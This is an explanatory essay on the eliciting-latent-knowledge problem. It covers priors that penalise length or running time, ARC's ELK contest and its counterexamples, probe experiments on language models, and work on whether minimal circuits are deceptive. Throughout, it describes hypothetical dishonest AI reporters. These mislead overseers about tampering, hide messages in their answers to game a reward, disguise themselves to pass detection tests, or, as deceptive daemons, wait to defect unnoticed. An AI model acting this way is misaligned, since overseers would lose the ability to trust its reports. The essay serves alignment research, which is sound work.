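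The simplicity prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of an output x is the sum of the weights of all programs that print x. The prior ignores running time, and no algorithm can compute it.

Leonid Levin scores a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps as ℓ + log₂ t, so doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) builds a prior directly on this score, giving each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior comes from a procedure that works in phases. In phase i, a computer runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so a program first finishes in phase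 ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. The prior weights phase i by 2^(−i) and each program that finishes in it by a further 2^(−ℓ). A program's total weight is about 2^(−2ℓ)/t, which counts its length twice.

The three can disagree. For example, program A might have 100 bits and need 2⁴⁰ steps, while program B has 120 bits and needs 2¹⁰ steps.

| Prior | Weight, up to a constant | Cost of A in bits | Cost of B in bits | Favoured program |
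|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 2^(−ℓ) | 100 | 120 | A, by a factor of 2²⁰ |
| Length plus log time | 2^(−ℓ)/t | 140 | 130 | B, by a factor of 2¹⁰ |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 240 | 250 | A, by a factor of 2¹⁰ |

Filan and colleagues prove that forecasts based on speed priors can be accurate. If a deterministic polynomial-time program generates the bits, a forecaster who uses either speed prior makes a number of errors that grows only as the logarithm of the number of bits. For random sources, they prove a bound only for their own prior. The bound covers every source whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor. Over n bits, the forecaster's expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the source by at most a constant times √(n log n). Neither prior is practical as it stands, because no polynomial-time algorithm computes either.

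These theorems give a worst-case guarantee over sources, but they assume the forecaster sees the correct bit after each guess. Nobody can supply the correct answer when a plan has fooled everyone watching, so the theorems don't cover the questions people most need an honest reporter to answer.

### From prior to penalty

Bayes' rule turns a prior over reporters into a penalty added to the training loss. Suppose a reporter r has prior weight 2^(−c(r)) and assigns probability P to the answers in the training data. Its weight after training is proportional to P × 2^(−c(r)), so the reporter with the largest weight minimises −log₂ P + c(r). The first term is a standard measure of loss, and c(r) is the penalty for length, time or both.

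Christiano and colleagues use a version in which training minimises loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two reporters fit the data equally well, any positive λ makes training favour the one with the lower penalty.

Unlike the formulas, their sketches penalize running time itself rather than its logarithm. Under Levin's formula, a reporter 10⁸ bits longer than its rival would have to run 2^(10⁸) times faster to score equally well. A penalty on log time would therefore almost never affect which reporter is chosen when their lengths differ by millions of bits, but a penalty on time itself can.

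Labelling errors still favour the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues would count finding a penalty that favours honesty as great progress. The only thing favouring the dishonest reporter would then be a small number of bad labels, and developers could look for training examples with an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns.

### Length

A human simulator needs a model of everything people believe and how those beliefs relate. A direct translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, which seems shorter. Developers could also train a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator would then need very few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

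But unlike the human model, the translator may have to be longer for some predictors than for others. Suppose the predictor works in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects and finally people. Each layer between the predictor's concepts and the human ones can make the translator longer.

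A length penalty can favour the honest reporter when the predictor is small and the human simulator when it is large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulator has a fixed length of 10⁸ bits and the translator, which reports honestly, has 10⁶ + 0.01N bits, where N is the number of variables in the predictor. With N = 10⁹, the translator has 1.1 × 10⁷ bits, about a ninth of the simulator's length, so the penalty selects it. With N = 10¹⁰, it has 1.01 × 10⁸ bits and is slightly longer than the simulator. With N = 10¹¹, it is ten times longer. The lengths are equal at N = 9.9 × 10⁹. Adding 1,000 variables at that point lengthens the translator by 10 bits, which is enough for the simplicity prior to favour the simulator by a factor of about 1,000.

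Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects with typical sizes and ways of moving. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use to describe the objects grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is shorter.

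The real world has finite complexity, as Christiano and colleagues concede, so the translation cannot keep getting longer forever. Whether a given predictor is past the point of reversal depends on the quantity that the invented example arbitrarily sets at 0.01.

### Computation time

A penalty on computation seems at first to fail in the same way. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a translator may have to examine a great many of them to answer almost any question, even though it does little with each. Once the predictor is large enough, a simulator with a fixed running time would be faster.

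The simulator's running time, however, need not be fixed. The simulator from the later rounds of ARC's game does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, which can take an enormous number of steps. The translator can reuse the difficult inference that the predictor has already done to forecast the video, while the simulator has to start again from the video. As predictors become more capable, they may do more of this work in advance, so the translator's advantage could grow along with the computation it needs.

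Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the translator needs a million steps to find the answer in the predictor's variables, and that the simulator has to try every combination of k unknown yes-or-no facts, which takes 2ᵏ steps. The simulator is faster if k is below about 20, but at k = 40 it needs about a trillion steps, a million times as many as the translator.

The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions involve only easy inference. Christiano and colleagues doubt that inference is easy in general, since the world contains problems such as recovering the text of an encrypted message. But a strong cipher would probably defeat the predictor too, so both reporters would fail and the question wouldn't distinguish between them. A training question is useful only if the predictor has solved it, people can label it correctly, and the simulator can answer it only slowly.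 The simulator must also have no easier way to speed up than becoming honest.

Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset and thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones. They would also accept a partial success, in which a penalty makes honest translation a useful step inside a reporter that also uses dishonest shortcuts. Developers could then search for a translator that performs well when combined with those shortcuts, and discard the shortcuts. They thought it less than 50% likely that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

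### Variables the predictor computes late

Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. If a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later rips, the predictor may work out that the theft happened long before it predicts the rip. An honest reporter can answer at that point, but a simulator has to wait for the rest of the video because its answer depends on what people will see.

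Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables it reads, then penalizing it for all the computation that went into them. The penalty also includes the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here it answers "safe" while an honest reporter is still waiting for the predictor to finish. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without producing a wrong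 answer there, the penalty favours it.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give meaningless answers with another predictor. A simulator reads only the variables that represent the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way.

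Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a reporter according to how many predictors it works with. Nobody can count these directly, so the proposed algorithm searches for the simplest predictor that makes the reporter's answers look plausible. The penalty has two parts, the reporter's complexity and how much more complex the real predictor is than the simplest one. A smaller second part may offset the length of a long translator, since knowing how a predictor represents human concepts reveals a good deal about the predictor.

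In the invented example with N = 10¹¹, the translator is about 9 × 10⁸ bits longer than the simulator. If describing the predictor takes 10¹¹ bits, the translator needs to shorten that description by only about 0.9% to offset its own extra length.

A dishonest reporter can avoid this penalty by containing a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, it checks one randomly chosen detail of the actual predictor against the copy. If the detail matches, it simulates a person, and if not, it outputs nonsense, so it works with exactly one predictor. If the copy takes 10¹¹ bits, this reporter is much longer than the translator. But a large predictor can have a short description, as when a model of physics applies the same few laws to every atom. If 10⁷ bits are enough to describe all 10¹¹ variables, the simulator and its copy together take 1.1 × 10⁸ bits, about a ninth of the translator's length.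 The translator remains longer because it can be shortened by at most the 10⁷ bits needed to describe the whole predictor.

Christiano and colleagues don't consider the matter entirely settled. A good predictor must also know which arrangements of atoms are likely to occur in the room, including people and their psychology, and that knowledge can't be very simple.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a variant that penalizes reporters for being close to consistent with many predictors. A simulator with a spot check differs only slightly from an ordinary simulator, so this variant should penalize both. The same document considers proposals that add human-prediction tasks to the training objective, to distinguish a human simulator from a translator. These proposals could fail if the simulator is obfuscated, because it could then do badly on the extra tasks, and extracting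 its human model could be harder than learning one from scratch.

### Inconsistency across inputs

A reporter's answers may each look reasonable and still form a strange pattern. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, there is a 1% chance on ordinary inputs that the SmartVault stops a robber and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. Some innocuous-looking feature of the plan, such as repeated access to one memory location, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this, but people haven't, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

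When the feature is present, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. The human simulator explains each of these videos as a person would, treating a successful defence and tampering as equally likely. It therefore reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both, whereas independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and the two don't tend to exclude each other. People can notice the negative correlation in the human simulator's reports and penalize it, even if they can't tell which answer is right for any single video.

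This penalty forces a dishonest reporter to consider other inputs before it answers. Complexity theorists have studied a similar effect in interrogations. A verifier with little computing power can check a much wider range of claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without either knowing what the other was asked.

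The breaker responds with a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers, finds the correlations that people would consider suspicious, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. This reporter has to know in which direction people misjudge the video, and finding out could require running the enormous predictor many times. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human net has size H and the predictor has size 10¹²H, a model of size 2H could reveal many human errors with negligible computation. Such a reporter might even appear more consistent than the honest one.

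Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight. They think it quite possible that, under some consistency check, honest reporting would take much less computation than any convincing imitation of it.

### Whether training can reach an honest reporter

A penalty can select an honest reporter only if training can find one. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, noted that the 2021 report asks for a solution that works even if correct translation is arbitrarily complex to compute. A search procedure usually has to run the candidates it evaluates. If the right one needs more computation than is available, the search will fail whatever penalty it uses. Demski concluded that someone must either narrow the problem or argue that translation can't be that hard.

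Christiano replied that translation may be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but he didn't think it would be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. On his informal definition, a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact to lower its loss. A reporter for such facts should then need little more complexity than the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human model. The translator of 10⁶ + 0.01N bits fits this description. Its length has no upper limit, but for large predictors it stays near 1% of N. It would be practical to train, but the length penalty would still favor the simulator.

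One critic objected that useful questions go beyond what the predictor explicitly represents. A predictor may represent the locations of the diamond and the walls, but a reporter still has to calculate whether the diamond is inside, and other questions may need much longer calculations. For a fixed list of questions, the amount of calculation is at least limited. People can work out the limit by breaking each question into simpler ones until they reach facts that the predictor represents directly, then adding up the calculations.

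Demski tried to make "knowledge" precise using Levin complexity, ℓ + log₂ t, where ℓ is a program's length in bits and t is its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of a fact if some program with complexity below L can read the fact from a record of the predictor's computation. The program may decline to answer, but must be right whenever it does answer. The definition is lenient about running time. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes up to 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any computer, but adds only 128 bits to the complexity. Demski doesn't mind if the definition counts too much as knowledge, since a reporter that tells people more than the predictor could use is still safe. He worries more that it leaves out too much, since a program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count.

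Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that no rule for choosing a reporter can work for every predictor if the rule ignores the predictor. Two predictors may forecast the same video even though only one represents the theft. A reporter that is honest for one may be a human simulator for the other, so a rule based only on the reporter's structure will sometimes choose wrongly. This counts against a plain length penalty, but it doesn't by itself rule out the penalties on late variables or on working with many predictors, because those depend on the predictor. One commenter expected a translator attached to the wrong predictor to produce incoherent output rather than imitate a person.

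Gao also considered that the problem might be easier in practice than in the worst case. Language models learn from human text, so they may adopt the human concepts in it, and the translation from their concepts to ours would then be short. He had become less optimistic about this, because a sufficiently powerful predictor would do better with concepts unlike ours, in the limit simulating something like individual air molecules. That argument doesn't settle which concepts existing models use.

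### Probes in language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) gave an early experimental answer in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. For example, when an addition problem mentioned Bob, the models were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

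Mallen and colleagues used linear probes as reporters. A linear probe scores whether an answer is true by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network. In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This reproduces some of the ambiguity in the SmartVault. On Alice's questions, the true answer is also what the model will output, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two differ only on Bob's questions, which aren't used in training.

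Each probe is scored by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On hard questions, a probe with access to correct labels in Alice's context averaged 0.87, and a probe trained to reproduce Bob's errors averaged 0.53. The best method, which shows the model each question with both possible answers attached, scored 0.79. It recovered about 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

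Results varied across question sets more than the averages show. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on some sets but only 40% on a set of science questions, even excluding two sets where the gap was too small to measure reliably.

The layer also mattered. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A linear probe for a model with 7 billion parameters has only a few thousand weights, far too few to contain a model of human reasoning. It can still be dishonest, because the late layers already represent the wrong answer and the probe only has to read it. A short description alone therefore doesn't ensure that a probe reports the truth. Mallen and colleagues instead choose the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training distribution as at the best layer. This is close to ARC's penalty on late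 variables, which Christiano and colleagues compared to attaching an answering component at every layer and preferring the early ones.

They also tested a method that uses correct labels only to decide which end of its scale means "true". It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one. Probes found this way rarely followed the model's output, but they recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all questions. Rewording the prompts for one model reduced the recovered share from 67% to about zero.

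Flagging untruthful answers was easier than correcting them. A detector that had learned the usual probe scores on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

These models can't reproduce the case that worries ARC most. Scoring a probe requires known answers, and the questions are about things people understand, such as sums, cities and whether a review is positive or negative. Fine-tuning also taught each model to give the right answers in Alice's context. The results show that a truthful signal often survives in the middle layers when the output is wrong, but not that a probe would find one where the model's concepts are unfamiliar to people.

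Later experiments have mostly hidden particular facts in a model and tried to recover them. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, although the word appeared in neither its training data nor the prompt. Methods that read the model's activations recovered the word, and so did black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The best technique in every setting was a black-box one in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

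*MechELK* (2026) combines several methods for reading and altering activations, and reports that it identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external reporter with a second persona, trained inside the model to report on the model's internal states. Evidence since 2023 is encouraging for secrets that people would recognise. Even for these secrets, a 78.3% success rate means missing more than one case in five, and a developer would have to worry about those cases when facing a deliberate search for plans that escape the reporter.

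### Reporters without a goal

The human simulator comes from the training data, not from a hostile goal. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that it can reach an answer by reasoning as people do, without explicitly predicting what they think. The more human biases appear in the labels, the more likely training is to produce a simulator that explicitly predicts human opinions.

Incoherence would probably make some of the elaborate counterexamples less likely. A reporter that disguises suspicious correlations has to coordinate its adjustments over many inputs, and the inconsistency penalty could catch those adjustments if they varied from run to run. A plain human simulator needs no such coordination, and repeating the question can make it wrong more often. Suppose that it works out what a person would believe, but random noise reverses its yes-or-no answer one time in five.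 If a theft would fool everyone, a single run wrongly reports that the diamond is safe 80% of the time. A majority vote over five independent runs is wrong about 94% of the time, because it removes much of the noise.

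## When a dishonest reporter must itself be cheap to compute

For every penalty in its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could describe a dishonest reporter that might escape it. In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample known at the time. A strategy could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker had to assume something new about the world to describe a case where it failed.

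The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, which was reserved for an idea ARC hadn't considered that was either especially promising or took a new insight to break. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already thought about. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and 8 of them shared $70,000.

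### What the breaker could already assume

The contest rules list features of the world that a proposal had to handle simultaneously. These include the assumptions the breaker used against the penalty on computation time, so the direct translator (the honest reporter) may take any number of times more computation time than the human simulator.

A penalty on running time limits how much computation the breaker can use to disguise a dishonest reporter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dishonest simulator takes 10⁹ steps and the honest translator takes 10¹⁵. If a proposal can detect the plain simulator, the breaker can add a disguise. A disguise that makes the simulator 1,000 times slower leaves it 1,000 times faster than the translator, so the penalty still favours the simulator. If the disguise made it ten million times slower, the simulator would be slower than the translator, and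 the penalty would select the translator instead.

A counterexample therefore has to describe a dishonest reporter that passes the test and takes less computation than the honest one. For several proposals, ARC could describe the dishonest reporter but didn't know whether it could be computed efficiently. In those cases, ARC assumed it could and rejected the proposal as a full solution, but paid a prize because the breaker had needed that assumption.

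### Looking for a human model inside the reporter

Several contestants wanted to detect a human simulator by looking for the model of human beliefs inside it. They could train a second AI to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well, or compare its structure with that of a known predictor of people.

The prediction task has to differ from ordinary reporting, because an honest reporter gives the same answers as people do to easy questions. For this task, contestants could use the answers people give when unsure, which the training data leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

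These tests in effect compare how much computation it takes to build a predictor of people from scratch and to build one from the reporter. Starting from a plain simulator makes the task much easier, while starting from a translator hardly helps. ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, which passes the test if undoing the obfuscation takes more computation than starting from scratch. The same obfuscation defeats two proposals that penalize reporters that are easy to convert into ones that work with many predictors.

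ARC cites indistinguishability obfuscation as an extreme illustration and says simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat each concrete proposal. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees slightly less than ARC's summary suggests, because it hides the human model only if some program of the same size with the same outputs would hide it.

One commenter on the results objected that obfuscation takes an enormous amount of computation. By 2017, an attempt to obfuscate a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. The breaker can answer that if obfuscation slows a program by a fixed factor, a large enough predictor will make honest translation slower still. That answer is sound under the contest's rules, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which each part of a network develops so that later parts can use its output.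 The commenter argued that another network could learn to use that output too.

ARC gave the best of these proposals honorable mentions. It already assumed that simulation could take far less computation than translation, and it thought some adequate disguise would be available, so it didn't count the obfuscated simulator as a further pessimistic assumption.

### Rewarding answers that another AI can use

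When a theft leaves the video unchanged, only the translator's answers change. Some contestants therefore suggested rewarding answers that are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A simulator can earn this reward by guessing. It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that a person would consider consistent with the video, then describes that world. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received honorable mentions.

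But random answers aren't very useful. Other contestants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. In other versions, the second AI forecasts later observations or tries to tamper with the sensors or defend them.

ARC considered this most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power. The guessing simulator's answers depend on the predictor's state, so an AI with unlimited computation might be able to work backward from them to that state. A limited AI might be unable to do this but still able to use the translator's answers, which describe the state in a simple form.

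A dishonest reporter could instead hide information in its answers for the second AI to read. The way it words an answer can carry a message, and so can its choice of answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose there are 20 such questions, each an independent yes-or-no question whose true answer is "no" 99% of the time. Honest answers convey about 1.6 bits in total, while a reporter that ignores the truth can convey 20. The reward then favours the dishonest reporter, which needs only an arbitrary convention that is easy to compute.

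ARC thought reporters could almost always hide information in these ways. It didn't consider this a substantive new assumption, so proposals that failed for this reason got only honorable mentions.

Better proposals restricted what the reporter could hide. Some removed differences in wording or allowed only a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter couldn't invent each one separately. It would then have to find an entire world that people would believe and whose details also carried the message. ARC acknowledged that this may be intractable. It could imagine cases where it is tractable, but called assuming so a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption" and awarded these proposals prizes.

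The assumption is easiest to accept for details unrelated to the task, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, which developers can avoid asking about. Tampering is more serious because once people suspect that someone has compromised the camera, they can no longer tell from the video what is in the room. Many accounts of the room are then believable, and they differ on whether any tampering took place. Developers care most about that question, and the reporter might answer it in whichever way gives the second AI the most information.

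### A similar reward in language models

Anthropic researchers have since trained language models with a reward much like this one, for a different purpose (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They trained one model to describe another model's activations in words and a second model to reconstruct the activations from the description. The first model is rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate, whether or not the description is true or even readable.

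Reconstruction is scored from 0 (no better than always guessing the average activation) to 1 (a perfect copy). Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and this typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the models in the study.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden information by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should have made reconstruction much worse if the wording carried a hidden message, but the score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. In early runs without Claude's summaries, however, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers think enough training would probably lead to hidden encoding.

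Paraphrasing can reveal a message in the wording but not one in the content, since rewording a false claim leaves it false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested the content by first training one system on summaries that Claude had been told to make false. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this system reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries. A Claude model that checked the descriptions against the original text judged 0.7% of the first system's claims plausible. The figure for the ordinary system was 7.6%, down from 21% before it was trained with the reconstruction reward.

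Both systems use copies of the same model and have the same limit on the length of their descriptions, so the false descriptions needed no extra computation. The experiment doesn't establish that the false descriptions contained a code, because much of the reconstruction may depend on the last word of the passage, which both systems usually quoted correctly. A system trained only on the part of each description about the last word scored 0.67. The false claims may instead have varied with the passage in a regular way that the second model learned to interpret.

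These results come from a small model and a small set of documents. Anthropic's system for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 made plausible claims about the theme of a passage 64% of the time, but plausible claims about details only 24% of the time. Neither system had to answer questions with known answers or pass the consistency checks that contestants proposed. The results still show that a reward based only on usefulness to another AI can be nearly as high for false statements as for more truthful ones.

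### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer, and a contestant who signed as "P" won prizes for proposals to keep the reporter from learning what people will see. In these proposals, a compressor turns the predictor's state into a shorter summary, and the reporter sees only the summary. The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. Developers could train the compressor to make the summary as short as possible, or penalize the compressor whenever another AI recovers the video from the summary.

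This keeps the video from the reporter, but the compressor still has access to everything. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor simulates the human to estimate how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers, then gives likelier sets shorter codes. The best code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a set with probability p. If a person who sees an intact diamond is 97% sure that all is well, the answers describing that situation need about 0.04 bits on average when many such cases are coded together. A set with probability 1% needs about 6.6 bits.

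The resulting summary is as short as possible and contains nothing about the video beyond what follows from the answers. It also reproduces every human mistake. An honest compressor would produce a longer summary, because it would keep some details of the predictor's state that mean nothing to people.

Finding this code may be infeasible. The obvious method lists every possible world, and even if only the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions matter, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. If a person's beliefs about the 100 questions are independent, the compressor can instead encode the answers one at a time, using 100 probabilities. But real beliefs about a burglary depend heavily on each other, and whether an approximation can be computed efficiently depends on how complex those dependencies are.

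ARC wrote that the proposal does seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. Approximations that take little compute exist in some settings, but ARC called relying on them a further pessimistic assumption, which is why these proposals earned prizes. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others, which would still be unsafe if it imitated people in cases of tampering.

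The awards aren't a precise measure of each proposal's strength. ARC said it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

### With and without a limit on the reporter's computation

A reporter with unlimited computation defeats all three kinds of proposal by brute force, without any cryptographic assumption. It can be a table listing the human answer to every question about every possible video, which contains no human model to extract. It can search through believable worlds until it finds one that carries its message, or list every combination of answers and compute the best code.

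A bounded reporter needs methods that take less computation, and nobody has proved whether such methods exist. The proposals also depend on computational hardness in opposite ways. Searching for the human model fails if unscrambling the reporter is infeasible, whereas the other two proposals work only if hiding a message in a believable world, or finding a nearly optimal code, is infeasible. Fast algorithms for all these problems would therefore make the first proposal more promising and the other two less so.

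A dishonest reporter is "cheap" here if it requires less computation than honest translation, even if it doesn't run in polynomial time. With a large enough predictor, even brute force meets this definition. For the 100 questions above, the predictor would need something like 10³⁰ variables, far more than anyone could train. A developer deciding whether to accept one of these schemes would therefore need estimates for models of realistic size. A guarantee would require proof that every dishonest reporter that passes the test requires more computation than the honest one.

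Pressure to save computation doesn't always favour honesty either. One proposal lets the predictor hand part of its work to a helper AI that reasons with human concepts. The predictor describes the situation in human terms and uses the helper's conclusions to improve its forecast. This could save the predictor some work if the description is honest, but not if it comes from a human simulator, which has already done the helper's reasoning.

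In ARC's counterexample, the predictor gives the helper a description of an invented situation, in which a computer in the corner of the room is running some calculation whose result will determine what happens next. The helper then works on that calculation, which the predictor needed anyway. This may save more computation than an honest description would, but the invented one has almost nothing to do with what is in the room.

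In the contest rules, ARC had said that better training data alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. It thought the most plausible way it could be wrong was if someone found a reliable way to make cheating computationally difficult, probably by having the AI help check the answers.

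## Whether a preference for fast or small models excludes deceptive ones

A human simulator may need less computation than an honest reporter, so penalties on computation can select the simulator. A deceptively aligned model, by contrast, seems to need more computation than an aligned one, because it has to do its task and also work out that doing the task well will serve its hidden goal. Training with a strong enough preference for models that need little computation might therefore never produce a deceptive one.

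Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, put this in terms of Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures all the computation a circuit does. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer with its own goal that makes good predictions because it has realised that only good predictors survive. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which ignores running time, but suspected that they would not arise under selection for efficiency alone. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods also strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped answering it would yield useful concepts.

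### Removing the decision to behave well

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a daemon has 1,050,000 gates and uses 50,000 of them to decide whether predicting well serves its goal. On every training problem the answer is "yes". Replacing those 50,000 gates with a wire fixed at "yes" gives a circuit of a million gates that makes the same predictions on those problems, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit. The smaller circuit is also safer, because it can't later decide to stop predicting well.

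Christiano offered this as an intuition and explained why it is hard to prove. The parts of a computation may be entangled. In the extreme case the daemon is obfuscated, and no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show this without an efficient way to build it.

The word "daemon" also lacks a definition precise enough for a theorem. One commenter considered the smallest circuit that simulates any computer program for a fixed number of steps. If its input is a program that simulates a scheming person, the circuit contains a schemer that came from the input rather than from minimising the circuit's size. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude problems with an optimizer built into them.

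Wei Dai raised a different objection, based on human evolution. People like tasty food because eating it helped their ancestors reproduce, but they don't think about how many descendants they will have when they eat. A small circuit for leaving descendants might likewise pursue food directly, and would keep doing so even where this no longer helped. Christiano agreed that his argument doesn't cover such a system, since it contains no decision to behave well that anyone could remove. He thought such systems were more likely than daemons but easier to deal with, because developers could test them in a wider range of situations, whereas a daemon would wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

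### Hubinger's construction

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term "deceptive alignment", tried to answer Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He describes each task by its possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of starting in each state and moving between states, and a reward for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it can expect. He counts as deceptive any policy that generalises in a way that causes a malign failure, which is broader than deceptive alignment. The argument goes as follows:

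1. Take a set of tasks, such as classifying images on the basis of some labelled examples. Let L be the smallest circuit whose average return over these tasks is at least some number B.
2. Assume that L works by machine learning, so that for each task it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
3. Assume that for at least one of the tasks, the policy L finds is deceptive.
4. Combine the tasks into one. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random with equal probability, and stays in that task until the end.
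5. Any circuit's return on the combined task equals its average return on the original ones. The smallest circuit with a return of at least B is therefore L again, and L behaves deceptively in some states.

If both assumptions hold, there is a single task whose smallest adequate circuit is deceptive. The proof is short because steps 4 and 5 only repackage many tasks as one. A commenter pointed out that it doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. It also doesn't depend on the assumption in step 2, that L works by learning. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general, but replied that the learning story gives a reason to believe the assumption in step 3.

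A fast search for policies need not find fast policies, because the pressure for a small circuit applies to L but not to the policies L finds. L must contain enough gates to run whatever policy it finds. Suppose that it has room for policies of up to a million steps, and that for some task an honest policy takes 500,000 steps and a deceptive one 900,000. Both fit, so neither requires more gates in L. If the search inside L favours policies with short descriptions, it may choose the deceptive one.

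The performance requirement also allows this, because it is an average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 tasks, complete failure on one of them lowers the average by at most 0.001.

Critics mostly objected to the assumption that learning is the most efficient method. People train image classifiers because they can't write down a good one, but the smallest circuit could have the answer built in even if nobody knows how to find it. Hubinger replied that a table of stored answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure does not. If each stored answer takes 10,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes 10¹², the table is smaller for fewer than 100 million tasks and larger for more.

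This reply works better for small circuits than for fast programs. A circuit includes the whole table, but a program can look up just the entry it needs, which takes about 27 comparisons in a sorted list of 100 million. A large collection of specialised shortcuts would also fall between a table and a learner, and one commenter thought the most efficient solution would probably look like that. Hubinger's example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function is more persuasive, since it is hard to see what could do this for a huge range of functions more efficiently than a general search.

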